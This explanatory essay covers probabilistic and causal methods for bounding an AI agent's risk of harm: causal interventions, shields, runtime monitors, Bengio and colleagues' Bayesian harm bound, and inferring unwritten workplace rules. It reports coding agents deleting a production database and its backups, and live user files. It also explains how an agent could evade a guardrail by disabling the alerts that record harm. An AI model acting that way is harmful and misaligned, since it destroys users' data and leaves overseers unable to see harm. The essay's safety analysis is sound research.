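# Probabilistic and causal models for specifying and monitoring what an AI system may do

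## Probability, causation and the region of permitted actions

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out, such as editing files, sending messages, calling other software or steering a vehicle. The usual way to specify which actions it may take is a list of rules. Researchers in formal verification, machine learning and AI safety have developed another way, which uses a model of the agent's surroundings to estimate what each action would lead to. Whether an action is allowed then depends on its estimated consequences rather than on what kind of action it is. The same model can run alongside the agent and raise an alarm when the agent's behavior goes outside the permitted bounds.

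*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a research programme for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. It divides the work among a world model, which describes how actions lead to outcomes, a safety specification, which states the property the system must have, and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification by a proof or a bound on a probability. The world model need not be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will work. But the guarantee holds only relative to that model, so it depends heavily on what the model's builders include.

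### A limit on risk in place of a list

Write H = 1 for the event that harm occurs, s for the situation as far as the agent can tell, and C for the harm threshold, the highest probability of harm at which an action is still acceptable. The permitted region in situation s is then

R(s) = { a : P(H = 1 | do(a), s) ≤ C }

or in words, all actions a whose probability of harm in that situation is at most C. An action outside the region is a departure. The notation do(a) means that the agent itself carries out the action, as opposed to someone observing that the action took place. The distinction looks pedantic until one puts numbers to it.

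A fixed list of actions does not take the state s of the environment into account. In April 2026 a coding agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses, with a single call to the firm's cloud provider. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reproduces one of the written rules that the agent recited afterwards, which forbade destructive commands in git, the standard version-control tool, unless the user asked for them. The call that erased the database was not a git command. Cloud calls can be added to the list, but deleting a storage volume is harmless when an independent copy exists and ruinous when none does, and a list of commands cannot distinguish these cases unless it also refers to the copy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on blocking a learning agent's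 unsafe actions, says the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, and argues that this need is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment. Lists remain the better choice for actions that are harmful in every state, since anyone can read them and nobody has to estimate a probability.

Setting C to zero would be cautious but often useless. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with a classical shield, a guardrail that engineers compute from a model of the environment. The shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state, and that may be most actions.

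Even with C above zero, the region can be empty, because in some situations every action is too risky. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define their region through safety instead of harm. An action qualifies if, after it, the agent can still complete a set number of steps safely with probability at least 1 − θ, so θ plays the role of C. When no action qualifies, their shield allows those within a small margin of the safest one available. In the same situation, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, end the run, which is suitable for a program that tidies files but less suitable for a car in the middle of a junction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) avoids an empty region by blocking an action only if its risk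 exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set amount, but this puts no absolute limit on risk.

The risk estimate has a margin of error, and someone must decide which end of it to use. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is between 10% and 30% under a limit of 20%. A shield that uses the upper bound blocks the action, while one that uses the lower bound allows it. Using the lower bound may allow actions that exceed the limit, but a shield that blocks too much can keep the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the margin.

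### Deleting a file

Suppose an agent tidies a company's storage and may delete files. The model has three yes-or-no variables: whether a file has a backup (B), whether someone deletes the file (D) and whether the company loses the data (L), which is the harm. So far, only human staff have deleted files, and the company has kept logs. The figures are invented.

| | Backup exists | No backup |
|---|---|---|
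| Share of all files | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that staff deleted the file | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of loss after deletion | 0.01 | 0.8 |

For simplicity, we assume that files nobody deletes stay safe. The three variables form a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities conditional on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Arrows run from backup (B) to deletion (D), because staff checked for a backup before deleting, and from both backup and deletion to loss (L). The probability of any combination of values for the three variables is the product of the matching table entries, P(B) × P(D | B) × P(L | B, D). The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) uses a network of the same shape, in which rain affects a sprinkler and both affect whether the grass is green.

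Now take a file that staff deleted. How likely is it that it had a backup? Bayes' rule gives the answer by weighing how probable the observation is under each possibility:

P(B | D) = P(D | B) × P(B) / P(D)

Staff deleted half of all files, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The rule therefore gives 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9. Learning that a file was deleted raises the probability that it had a backup from 0.5 (the prior) to 0.9 (the posterior). The rule also applies to whole theories, each a complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. The posterior of a theory is proportional to its prior times the probability of the data under that theory.

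The risk of loss among deleted files follows directly. Nine in ten had a backup and one in ten had none, so

P(L | D) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089

With C = 0.1, a guardrail that takes its risk estimate from the logs lets the agent delete.

### Seeing a deletion and causing one

That guardrail is seriously wrong because the figure of 0.089 describes files that staff chose to delete, mostly because a backup existed. An agent that deletes whatever it comes across doesn't select files this way, so only half of the files it deletes will have a backup.

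A causal model is a network whose arrows also tell what changes when somebody sets a variable from outside. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the standard definition of such an intervention: do(X = x) replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves all other functions alone. For the file agent, do(D = 1) removes the arrow from backup to deletion. The share of files with a backup stays at 0.5, and the risk becomes

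P(L | do(D = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.405

This is four times the threshold, so the deletion falls outside the permitted region. The two calculations differ only in the weights on each kind of file, which are 0.9 and 0.1 in the logs and 0.5 and 0.5 for the agent. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) gives the general formula for this graph as Σ_z P(Y | X, Z) P(Z), where Z (here the backup) affects both the action X and the outcome Y.

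More logs would make the estimated loss rate of 0.089 more precise, but they would not reveal the agent's risk. Pearl sorts questions into three levels, seeing, doing and imagining, and holds that passive observation alone cannot answer a question about doing, however large the data. *TRACE* (2026) applies this ordering to AI agents as a rule that an association cannot by itself authorise an intervention. The logs can also overstate the risk. If staff had deleted mainly the files without a backup, with the 0.9 and 0.1 swapped, the loss rate in the logs would be 0.721, and the agent's risk would still be 0.405.

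The causal model's answer depends on an assumption that nobody can check from the logs. Suppose instead that staff never looked for backups, and that the storage system itself copies nine files in ten at the moment of deletion, while one undeleted file in ten has a copy for other reasons. The arrow would then run from deletion to backup, but the logs would be exactly the same, and 0.089 would be the correct risk for the agent as well. Pearl makes the same point about his own three-variable graph, which has an arrow between every pair of variables and hence no testable implications, so the data can neither refute nor support it. Choosing between the two models requires knowing how the staff and the storage system work, or running a randomised trial, which here would mean deleting files at random.

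The region changes with what the agent finds out. If it checks for a backup first, the result becomes part of the situation s. Deleting a file carries a risk of 0.01 if it has a backup and 0.8 if it doesn't, so the agent may delete only the files with backups. The check therefore lets the agent delete half of the files without any change to C.

Even then, the variables reduce a detailed state to the few features that the model tracks, and real storage can break this abstraction. PocketOS had recent backups, but they sat on the same volume as the live data, as Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, so one call removed both. A model that assigned a loss probability of 0.01 whenever a backup existed would have approved that call. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that cleaned out a test copy containing folders that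 were really pointers to live files, and so deleted 48,218 of those files. That account rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. Cases like these, in which no theory in the model's set is true, are called misspecification.

### What would have happened otherwise

Some judgements about harm concern a single past case, such as whether a different choice would have saved a lost file. These judgements are counterfactual, and making them requires more than the probability tables.

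Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, use a party example to show that the same conditional probabilities can give different answers to a counterfactual question, depending on the mechanism behind the exceptions. When Ann goes to a party, Bob goes with probability 0.9, and when she stays away, he stays away with probability 0.9. Tonight neither came, and we want the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had. If he misses parties she attends only because he is sometimes ill or busy, the answer is 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with Ann, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because tonight he did the same as she did and so cannot be angry.

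In the file example, suppose one log entry records that staff deleted a file and the company lost the data. Would the company still have lost the data if staff had deleted the file but a backup had existed? *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) sets out the standard three-step procedure for answering such questions.

1. Abduction updates the model on what happened. By Bayes' rule the probability that this file already had a backup, and that the backup failed, is 0.009 / 0.089, or about 0.10.
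2. Action sets the variable in question from outside, here B = 1, with the deletion held in place.
3. Prediction computes the outcome in the altered model. If the file already had a backup, nothing has changed and the data still disappears. If it had none, the new backup saves the data almost always, failing with a probability of at most 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125.

The answer is between 0.10 and 0.11, and, as with Bob, the exact value depends on how backups fail. For a fresh file with a backup, the risk of loss after deletion is 0.01. The answer is about ten times as high because the loss is evidence that this may have been one of the rare files whose backup did not work.

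The same framework can isolate an effect along a single causal path. Carey, Langlois and colleagues give the example of a teacher who may put a lecture online, which affects test results both by changing attendance and in other ways. Their notation expresses what the results would be if attendance responded as though the lecture were online while everything else stayed the same. To study agents, they add decisions and goals to the graph, which makes it a causal influence diagram.

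### Choosing what the limit applies to

The formula for R(s) determines which actions are permitted by comparing each action's risk with a threshold. This is the most common approach, but the probability of a bad outcome is sometimes the wrong thing to limit.

One alternative is to define the permitted region by the causal route an action takes to its result. Suppose that staff rate the file agent's work. The agent can raise its rating by keeping the storage in order or by getting staff used to expecting less. Only the first is acceptable, although both may produce the same ratings. Carey, Fox and Everitt describe a similar case, in which a recommender system earns more reward by shifting its users' preferences. A limit on how much preferences may change would be meant to keep them stable, whereas a path-specific objective removes the system's incentive to shift them.

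Limiting how much harm an action adds, compared with an alternative, permits a different set of actions than limiting the probability of harm. If a failing disk would destroy a file within the hour, deleting the file leads to loss with high probability but makes almost nothing worse, so a limit on risk forbids the deletion and a limit on added harm allows it. The actions permitted by a limit on added harm depend on which alternative is used as the baseline.

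A rule may also be unwritten. For example, staff might never delete anything from the contracts folder, even though no document forbids it. An observer with enough logs can infer the rule from their conduct by applying Bayes' rule to candidate rules instead of theories. The logs that led the guardrail to misjudge risk are good evidence here, because the question is now about what the staff do.

### Specifying and monitoring

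All of this concerns the specification, which defines what counts as harm or violation. Checking a running system against it is a separate job. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019), a survey of runtime verification, distinguishes the specification, which indicates the intended behaviour, from the monitor, which runs along with the system and examines its trace (the recorded sequence of states and actions). *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) builds on the same separation for monitors that intervene by suppressing, inserting or replacing actions. A monitor can therefore be faulty even if the specification is sound, or correctly enforce a specification that is wrong.

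A guardrail, in Bengio and colleagues' sense, checks whether a proposed action is admissible in its context before the system acts. A monitor follows the run and warns or intervenes when the system has left the permitted region or is likely to leave it. Some monitors predict what will happen using a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

A guardrail that checks each action separately only weakly limits the risk of harm over a whole run. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action has a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of harm over 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93, although no single action exceeds the limit C = 0.1. Limiting the probability for the whole run helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no guardrail can then both guarantee the limit and never interfere with a safe agent. Their argument also applies to deleting files.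 Suppose an agent is equally likely to encounter a contract or a database, deleting either means certain loss, and the limit for the run is 0.5. An agent that would delete only the contract or only the database is within the limit, but one that would delete whichever it encounters exceeds it. If the agent encounters the contract and tries to delete it, the guardrail cannot determine what the agent would have done with the database, so it must either interfere with a safe agent or let an unsafe one through.

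A monitor checks the whole trace of a single run. Ahrendt and colleagues contrast this with model checking, which considers all possible runs of a model and often fails because there are too many. A monitor may also have to delay its verdict. Under the rule "every deleted file had a backup", one deletion without a backup is a permanent violation. Until that happens, the verdict is "unknown", because the next action could still break the rule.

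The monitor again needs probabilities to judge patterns of actions. Suppose the company believes that its new agent is probably as careful as the staff were, and gives a chance of only 1 in 100 to the theory that it deletes files regardless of backups. The monitor then records ten deletions, five of them of files with a backup. Each deleted file has a backup with probability 0.9 if the agent is careful and 0.5 if it ignores backups, so the record is about 165 times as probable if it ignores them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent ignores backups rises from 0.01 to 0.63. An alarm at that point would come after five files had been deleted without a backup, and there would still be a probability of 0.37 that the agent was as careful as the staff.

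## A Bayesian upper limit on the probability of harm

The file-deleting agent worked from a single table of probabilities, but an agent new to a company has several theories of how the company's storage works. All of them fit the logs so far, yet they may predict very different results from a deletion. For this situation, Bengio and colleagues propose looking for a theory that is pessimistic about the action but still plausible given the data, and blocking the action if its probability of harm under that theory exceeds C. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under the pessimistic theory.

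### What an average hides

Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the data equally well, and one of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action would do harm, the vote goes wrong whenever the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Using the highest estimate of the probability of harm is safe, because the correct estimate cannot exceed it, but this lets the most pessimistic member veto any action. Since theories are not equally plausible in practice, Bengio and colleagues also account for each theory's plausibility, measured by its posterior probability.

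Suppose the agent wants to delete a storage volume, and four theories about the backups are still in play. The figures are again invented.

| Theory about the backups | Posterior | Probability of loss after deletion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies in another data centre | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Day-old copies in another data centre | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Copies that often fail to restore | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
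| Copies on the same volume | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average probability of loss, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.086, the sum of the last column. With C = 0.1, a guardrail that uses this average allows the deletion. But if the copies are on the same volume, as they were at PocketOS, the true probability of loss is 0.90.

The figure of 0.086 is fine as a forecast. If the posteriors are accurate, about 8.6% of such deletions across many companies with logs like these will end in a loss. But the agent works at only one of those companies. If that company keeps its copies on the live volume, each of the agent's deletions carries the same 90% risk of loss, and the guardrail will keep approving deletions until the losses have shifted the posteriors.

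### When observations are independent

The easier case is one in which the observations are independent of each other and all come from the same distribution, for example when a company tries to restore volumes picked at random. Write τ for a theory, τ* for the true one, and x for the situation together with the proposed action. The cautious theory τ′ is the one with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. Proposition 3.3 of the paper states that, from some number N of observations onwards,

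P(H = 1 | x, τ*) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ′)

The largest product in the table is 0.045, so the cautious theory is the one with copies on the same volume. The estimated probability of harm under that theory is 0.90, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

The proof starts from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949, which implies that, with enough independent data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other. Suppose that another theory then has the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. Its product is at least as large as the true theory's, but its posterior is smaller, so its probability of harm must be larger.

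The amount of data this takes depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. The monitor's ten recorded deletions in the previous section shifted the odds by a factor of 165, or about 1.7 per deletion. When theories predict nearly the same observations, the odds between them can stay almost unchanged for a very long time. The proof also requires that the true theory be in the set with a prior above zero, and that the set be countable, meaning its theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A set with a separate theory for every possible failure rate between 0 and 1 is not countable.

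A bigger practical weakness is that the proposition does not give N. Nobody can tell from the data that N has passed, because that would require knowing that the leading theory is true. Before N, the rule can fail. If the same-volume theory had a posterior of 0.03 instead of 0.05, its product would be 0.027. The theory of copies that fail to restore would then have the largest product, 0.030, and the estimate would drop to 0.30 even if the true risk was 0.90.

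### When the agent's actions shape the data

An agent that learns on the job doesn't get independent observations, because its actions affect what it observes next. The posterior probability of the true theory then need not approach 1, and can even stay near zero.

In one example, an agent has only two theories about a company's backups. The true theory, that they are faulty, has a prior of 0.25, and the rival theory, that they are sound, has a prior of 0.75. The company tests the backups only once. Sound backups always pass, and faulty ones pass with probability 0.05. A failed test would eliminate the rival theory. But if the backups pass, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.0125 / 0.7625, or about 0.016, by Bayes' rule. It stays there because the two theories agree about everything else the agent will observe.

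Proposition 4.2 limits how often this kind of bad luck can happen. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.25, the floor is 0.0125, close to the 0.016 in the example. Bengio and colleagues use a case of the same form to show that their inequality can hardly be improved.

The argument uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, W. In the example W starts at 1 / 0.25 = 4. A lucky pass raises it to 61, and a failed test lowers it to 1. Since the backups are in fact faulty, the expected value after the test is

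0.05 × 61 + 0.95 × 1 = 4

which is exactly where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity a supermartingale if its expected next value never exceeds its present one, and W is always a supermartingale. Bayes' rule multiplies W by a ratio, namely the average probability that all the theories gave to the new observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. To find the expected value, one weights each possible observation by its true probability, which cancels the denominator. That leaves W multiplied by a sum of average probabilities, and such a sum cannot exceed 1.

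In 1939 Jean Ville proved an inequality that limits the chance of W ever growing large. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share whose expected price never rises. Someone buys it and plans to sell if the price ever reaches twenty times what they paid. If the chance of that were greater than one in twenty, the plan would make money on average, which is impossible with such a share. So the chance that W ever reaches twenty times its starting value, which is the same event as the posterior falling to a twentieth of the prior, is at most 5%. This limit covers the whole run, however long it lasts, so a guardrail that checks a million actions doesn't incur a separate 5% risk on each.

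### From a floor to a limit on harm

The floor gives an upper limit on the probability of harm. In Proposition 4.3, this limit is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, as in the independent case, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. For the four theories about the storage volume, if each had a prior of 0.25, the limit would be 0.045 / 0.0125 = 3.6. This is correct but useless, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

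In the stronger version, the cautious estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories that have not become too improbable. This version sorts the theories by posterior, highest first, and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories above it. The ratio of these two posteriors is 1 for the fresh copies, 0.25 / 0.85 = 0.29 for the day-old copies, 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105 for the copies that fail to restore, and 0.05 for the copies on the same volume.

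| α | Theories kept | Cautious estimate | Decision at C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Fresh copies, day-old copies | 0.02 | Allow |
| 0.1 | The same, and copies that fail to restore | 0.30 | Block |
| Just below 0.0125 | All four | 0.90 | Block |

By Propositions 4.4 and 4.5, if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. In that case, the true probability of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate, whatever action the agent proposes. This follows from the floor, because a posterior that never falls below δ times the prior always exceeds α, and the combined posterior it is compared with is at most 1.

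With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.25, the guarantee requires α to be below 0.0125, so it holds only for the last row of the table. At α = 0.2, the "cautious" estimate of 0.02 is lower than the plain average of 0.086 because the rule has discarded both theories that predict serious trouble.

The condition on α depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. Giving all theories the same prior solves this, but then α has to shrink as the number of theories grows. With a thousand equally probable theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of one in ten thousand can block any action that would be dangerous if the theory were true. A prior that favours simple theories would allow a larger α, but the guarantee would then hold only if the true theory is simple.

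### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a small simulated bandit problem in which exact Bayesian calculation is possible. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward. Here there are ten arms, each with its own combination of ten yes-or-no features. The agent can see the features but not the list of which ones are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

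If a single reward exceeds the best arm's average, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The best arm therefore explodes on half of all pulls. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so without a guardrail it tends to choose the dangerous ones. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of rewarded features is a theory, and all the theories have the same prior. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

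The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several values of C:

- the rule for independent data, which uses the theory with the largest product;
- the rule with α, which takes the worst theory among those it keeps;
- the plain average over all theories;
- a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true list and so the true probability of an explosion.

Even the cheating guardrail saved every agent only when C was small. At C = 0.1 the death rate was moderately high, and a short calculation shows why. The guardrail rejects an arm whose average is one below the best arm's, because it explodes with probability 0.16, but allows an arm two below the best, which explodes with probability 0.023. An agent that pulls such an arm 25 times has about a 0.44 chance of dying. At C = 0.01 the guardrail allows only arms at least three below the best, and the chance falls to about 0.03.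 This added safety lowers the agent's reward, because the arms most likely to explode also give the highest rewards.

The guardrail based on the average also prevented all deaths at small C, but not at larger values. Lowering α makes the rule that uses it stricter, because the maximum is then taken over more theories, and this reduces both deaths and reward. With a high α, the rule usually underestimated the harm of the dangerous actions, for the same reason that the storage example gave 0.02 at α = 0.2. The guarantee at δ = 0.05 would require α to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. The independent-data rule has no guarantee here, because the agent's choices determine what it observes, and different lists can produce identical rewards.

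The simulation also favours the average over theories, because it draws the true list at random from the same 1,024 lists, with the same probabilities, that the agent uses as its prior. Over many episodes, the average is therefore an accurate forecast of explosions. The case that motivates the method, in which the true theory is one the agent considers improbable, comes up only as often as the agent expects. A test in which the prior was seriously wrong about the truth would better show whether the extra caution is worthwhile.

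### Harm that the records miss

The bandit's explosions are impossible to overlook, but in most settings a person or system has to record harm, and the agent learns from that record. Suppose the company records a loss of data whenever its alert system opens a ticket. Harm means lost data under one theory and an opened ticket under another. As long as the alert system works, both theories predict the same records, so no number of records can show which theory is correct.

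The two theories make different predictions when the alert system fails. The agent deletes a volume and the data is lost, but no ticket appears. If the lost-data theory gave a loss a probability of 0.9, it gave the resulting record, which shows no loss, a probability of only 0.1. The ticket theory predicted no ticket and gave that record a probability of 1. The odds therefore shift tenfold towards the ticket theory, and a thousandfold after three such cases. The guarantee doesn't help here, because it protects the theory that generated the data, and the data came from the alert system. An agent looking for a way past the guardrail thus has a reason to disable the alerts first, since deletions without alerts are harmless under the ticket theory.

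Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to count tampering with the records as harm. Until the first failure, the two theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors still equals the ratio of their priors. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably still considers both theories, and the more pessimistic one determines the decision. Disabling the alerts then looks harmful when the agent first proposes it. This can stop the first act of tampering, but once a failure has slipped through, the data starts to count against the theory that describes real harm. The same happens if the alert system breaks down by itself, in which case the guardrail has no action to block.

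### Too much caution

Taking the worst case over many theories may leave the agent with few permitted actions. For the storage volume, a theory with a posterior of 0.05 was enough to forbid the deletion. Often the agent can easily find out which theory is right, here by looking up where the copies are. This is harder when only the dangerous action would provide the evidence. If a theory differs from the others only in its predictions about what happens after a deletion, and the guardrail forbids deletions because of it, the theory's posterior never falls and the agent never deletes anything.

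Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They want a method that never underestimates harm and does not massively overestimate it, and they suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes up that idea with an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its Bayesian uncertainty indicates that pursuing its goal is risky. The paper proves that the agent will not trigger any given event with a sufficiently simple description before a mentor has, but it leaves a version that a computer could run to future work.

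Another way to reduce overcaution is to start with a small permitted region and enlarge it as measurements come in. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) does this with an algorithm called SafeOpt, tested on therapeutic spinal cord stimulation, among other tasks. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that doctors already know to be safe, and adds another when nearby measurements leave enough of a margin. Suppose a patient's comfort must not fall below 5 and changes by at most 2 per unit of current. If measurements show that comfort is at least 8 at one setting, all settings within 1.5 units of it are safe. SafeOpt enlarges the permitted region by experimenting and never shrinks it. The harm bound requires no experiments, but the region it permits can shrink again when a pessimistic theory gains posterior probability.

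SafeOpt's safety depends on the error margins around its measurements. The theory calculates these from an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function, which roughly reflects how large and how wiggly the function is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that all implementations they knew of used rules of thumb instead, often a fixed multiple of the model's standard deviation. When they set the multiple to 2, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 simulated runs. With the theoretical margins and the correct norm, no runs did so, but with an incorrect norm of 2.5, 1,338 did, although the guarantee allows for only about 100. They see no way currently to derive the norm from what engineers know, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats that judgement. Their alternative, LoSBO,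 relies only on a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error, which an engineer might know. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but deliberately overestimates it from data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. The harm bound has a similar weakness, because the reliability of α depends on somebody's guess about the prior probability of the truth.

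### Computing the limit

With 1,024 theories, a computer can update every posterior after each pull. With a hundred features instead of ten, there would be about 10³⁰ theories, too many to update individually, and a theory of a company's storage, let alone of the world, has far more than a hundred parts. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, so that the heavy computation happens before the agent runs, and supplementing it with random sampling.

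Finding the cautious theory is harder than estimating the posteriors, because the search has to find improbable theories that predict harm. In the storage example, ten random draws from the posteriors would miss the same-volume theory with probability 0.6. The paper suggests concentrating the sampling on the theories with the highest scores, a long-established technique in optimisation. It also raises the possibility of deriving limits from partial explanations, much as a person considering a risky decision imagines a few ways it could go wrong without having a theory of everything. The present proofs cover only complete theories.

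Harm must also be defined precisely enough to have a probability. Company policies are written in ordinary language, and labelling enough examples by hand to pin down their meaning is impractical. The proposed system would learn several formal interpretations of a policy and keep a probability for each, so that an ambiguous sentence adds to the uncertainty instead of being settled arbitrarily.

Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that accurate posteriors require ever more computing power but not ever more data, so more powerful computers would make the system safer, contrary to most accounts of AI risk. He is right about the rule with α, because its guarantee holds from the first observation and a lack of data only makes the guardrail block more. The independent-data rule does need data, because it can fail until the true theory is the most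 probable. Both proofs also assume exact posteriors, but a neural network makes errors, and an agent that proposes many actions may learn which of them the network wrongly rates as safe. How to correct for that is another of the paper's open problems.

Later work has used the idea without settling these questions. *Position* (2026), which argues that the software coordinating AI agents should follow Bayesian decision theory, cites the bound as an example of how to screen harmful actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail for Bengio's Scientist AI proposal that compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. If the probability of loss is 0.086 with the deletion and 0.01 without it, the odds with the deletion are about 9 times the odds without it, and the guardrail blocks the action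 if this ratio is above its limit. To allow for errors in the network, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would set the limit conservatively and have the system abstain when it is very uncertain.

This guardrail gives up part of the 2025 bound's purpose, because Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior rather than the truth. They leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. A posterior probability of harm averages over theories, so in the storage example the same-volume theory would again contribute only 0.045 to the estimate. Whether the guardrail stopped the deletion would depend on how wide a margin its designers had chosen.

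## Inferring unstated rules from observed conduct

The harm bound only works once someone has specified what counts as harm. In most workplaces, part of that specification exists only in what people do. For example, staff never delete anything from the contracts folder. An AI system new to the workplace can treat each possible rule as a hypothesis about how people behave and update the rule's probability as it observes them. A more cautious system can stay close to what it has seen others do, without trying to infer the rules.

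### A shortcut that people avoid

Suppose a delivery robot is new to a hospital where a courtyard offers a shortcut between two wings. The robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that a rule forbids crossing the courtyard. If the rule exists, people avoid the shortcut 95% of the time, and if it doesn't, 30% of the time. These figures are invented. Each person who goes the long way multiplies the odds on the rule by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after three such people they are about 3.5 to 1, and the rule's probability is 0.78. If a fourth person then crosses the courtyard, the odds fall by a factor of 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, and the probability drops to 0.20.

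Now suppose the courtyard may often be wet, but the robot cannot see whether it is. If it is, staff in indoor shoes would avoid it as reliably as if there were a rule.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of three avoidances | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids the shortcut | 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.44 |
| No rule, but the courtyard is wet | 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.44 |
| No rule, and the courtyard is dry | 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.11 |

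The rule's probability never rises above 0.5, however many people avoid the shortcut, because the first two theories always predict the same behavior. A robot that had not considered wet ground would be more than 99.9% sure of the rule after seeing ten people avoid the shortcut. It would have mistaken a preference for a prohibition, and more observations of the same kind would only make it more confident. To tell the two apart, it would have to watch on a dry day or see someone reprimanded for crossing.

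Mistaking a preference for a prohibition does little harm here, since the robot only takes a longer route. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a robot on wheels has no reason to avoid wet ground just because the staff dislike it, so it could break a real rule. This favours keeping doubtful rules, but each false one shrinks the permitted region.

### Rules in an apple orchard

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that learn this way in a simulated orchard. The agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster where other apples surround them, and more slowly when the nearby river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory and the role of cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

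A rule is a function that takes what an agent has done so far and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. A rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition specifies a set of actions and an effect they must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

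The learner updates the probability of a rule ν each time it sees another agent take an action a in state s:

P(ν | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, ν) × P(ν), where P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

Q^ν(s, a) is the total reward the other agent can expect after the action if the rule is in force, including a penalty of 1 for breaking a prohibition. The learner therefore expects others to choose actions with high expected reward, though not every time, and a rule changes which actions those are.

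In a simplified case that ignores later events, an agent can either pick an apple or walk past it. Without a rule, picking is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the agent walks past with probability 1 / (1 + e), or 0.27. With a rule against picking, the penalty cancels the reward, so the agent walks past with probability 0.5. Each apple the agent walks past therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 1.9. Every candidate rule starts at a probability of 0.05, and the learner obeys it once that probability reaches 0.95, which here takes ten apples. A walk between two empty squares provides no evidence, because the rule doesn't change the value of either move.

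Two simplifications make the calculation feasible. The learner assumes that all the others know the rules and plan to comply with them, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes. It also updates its belief in each rule separately, as if no other rule existed, because the 68 candidate rules could form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, far too many to compare.

### Learning too many rules

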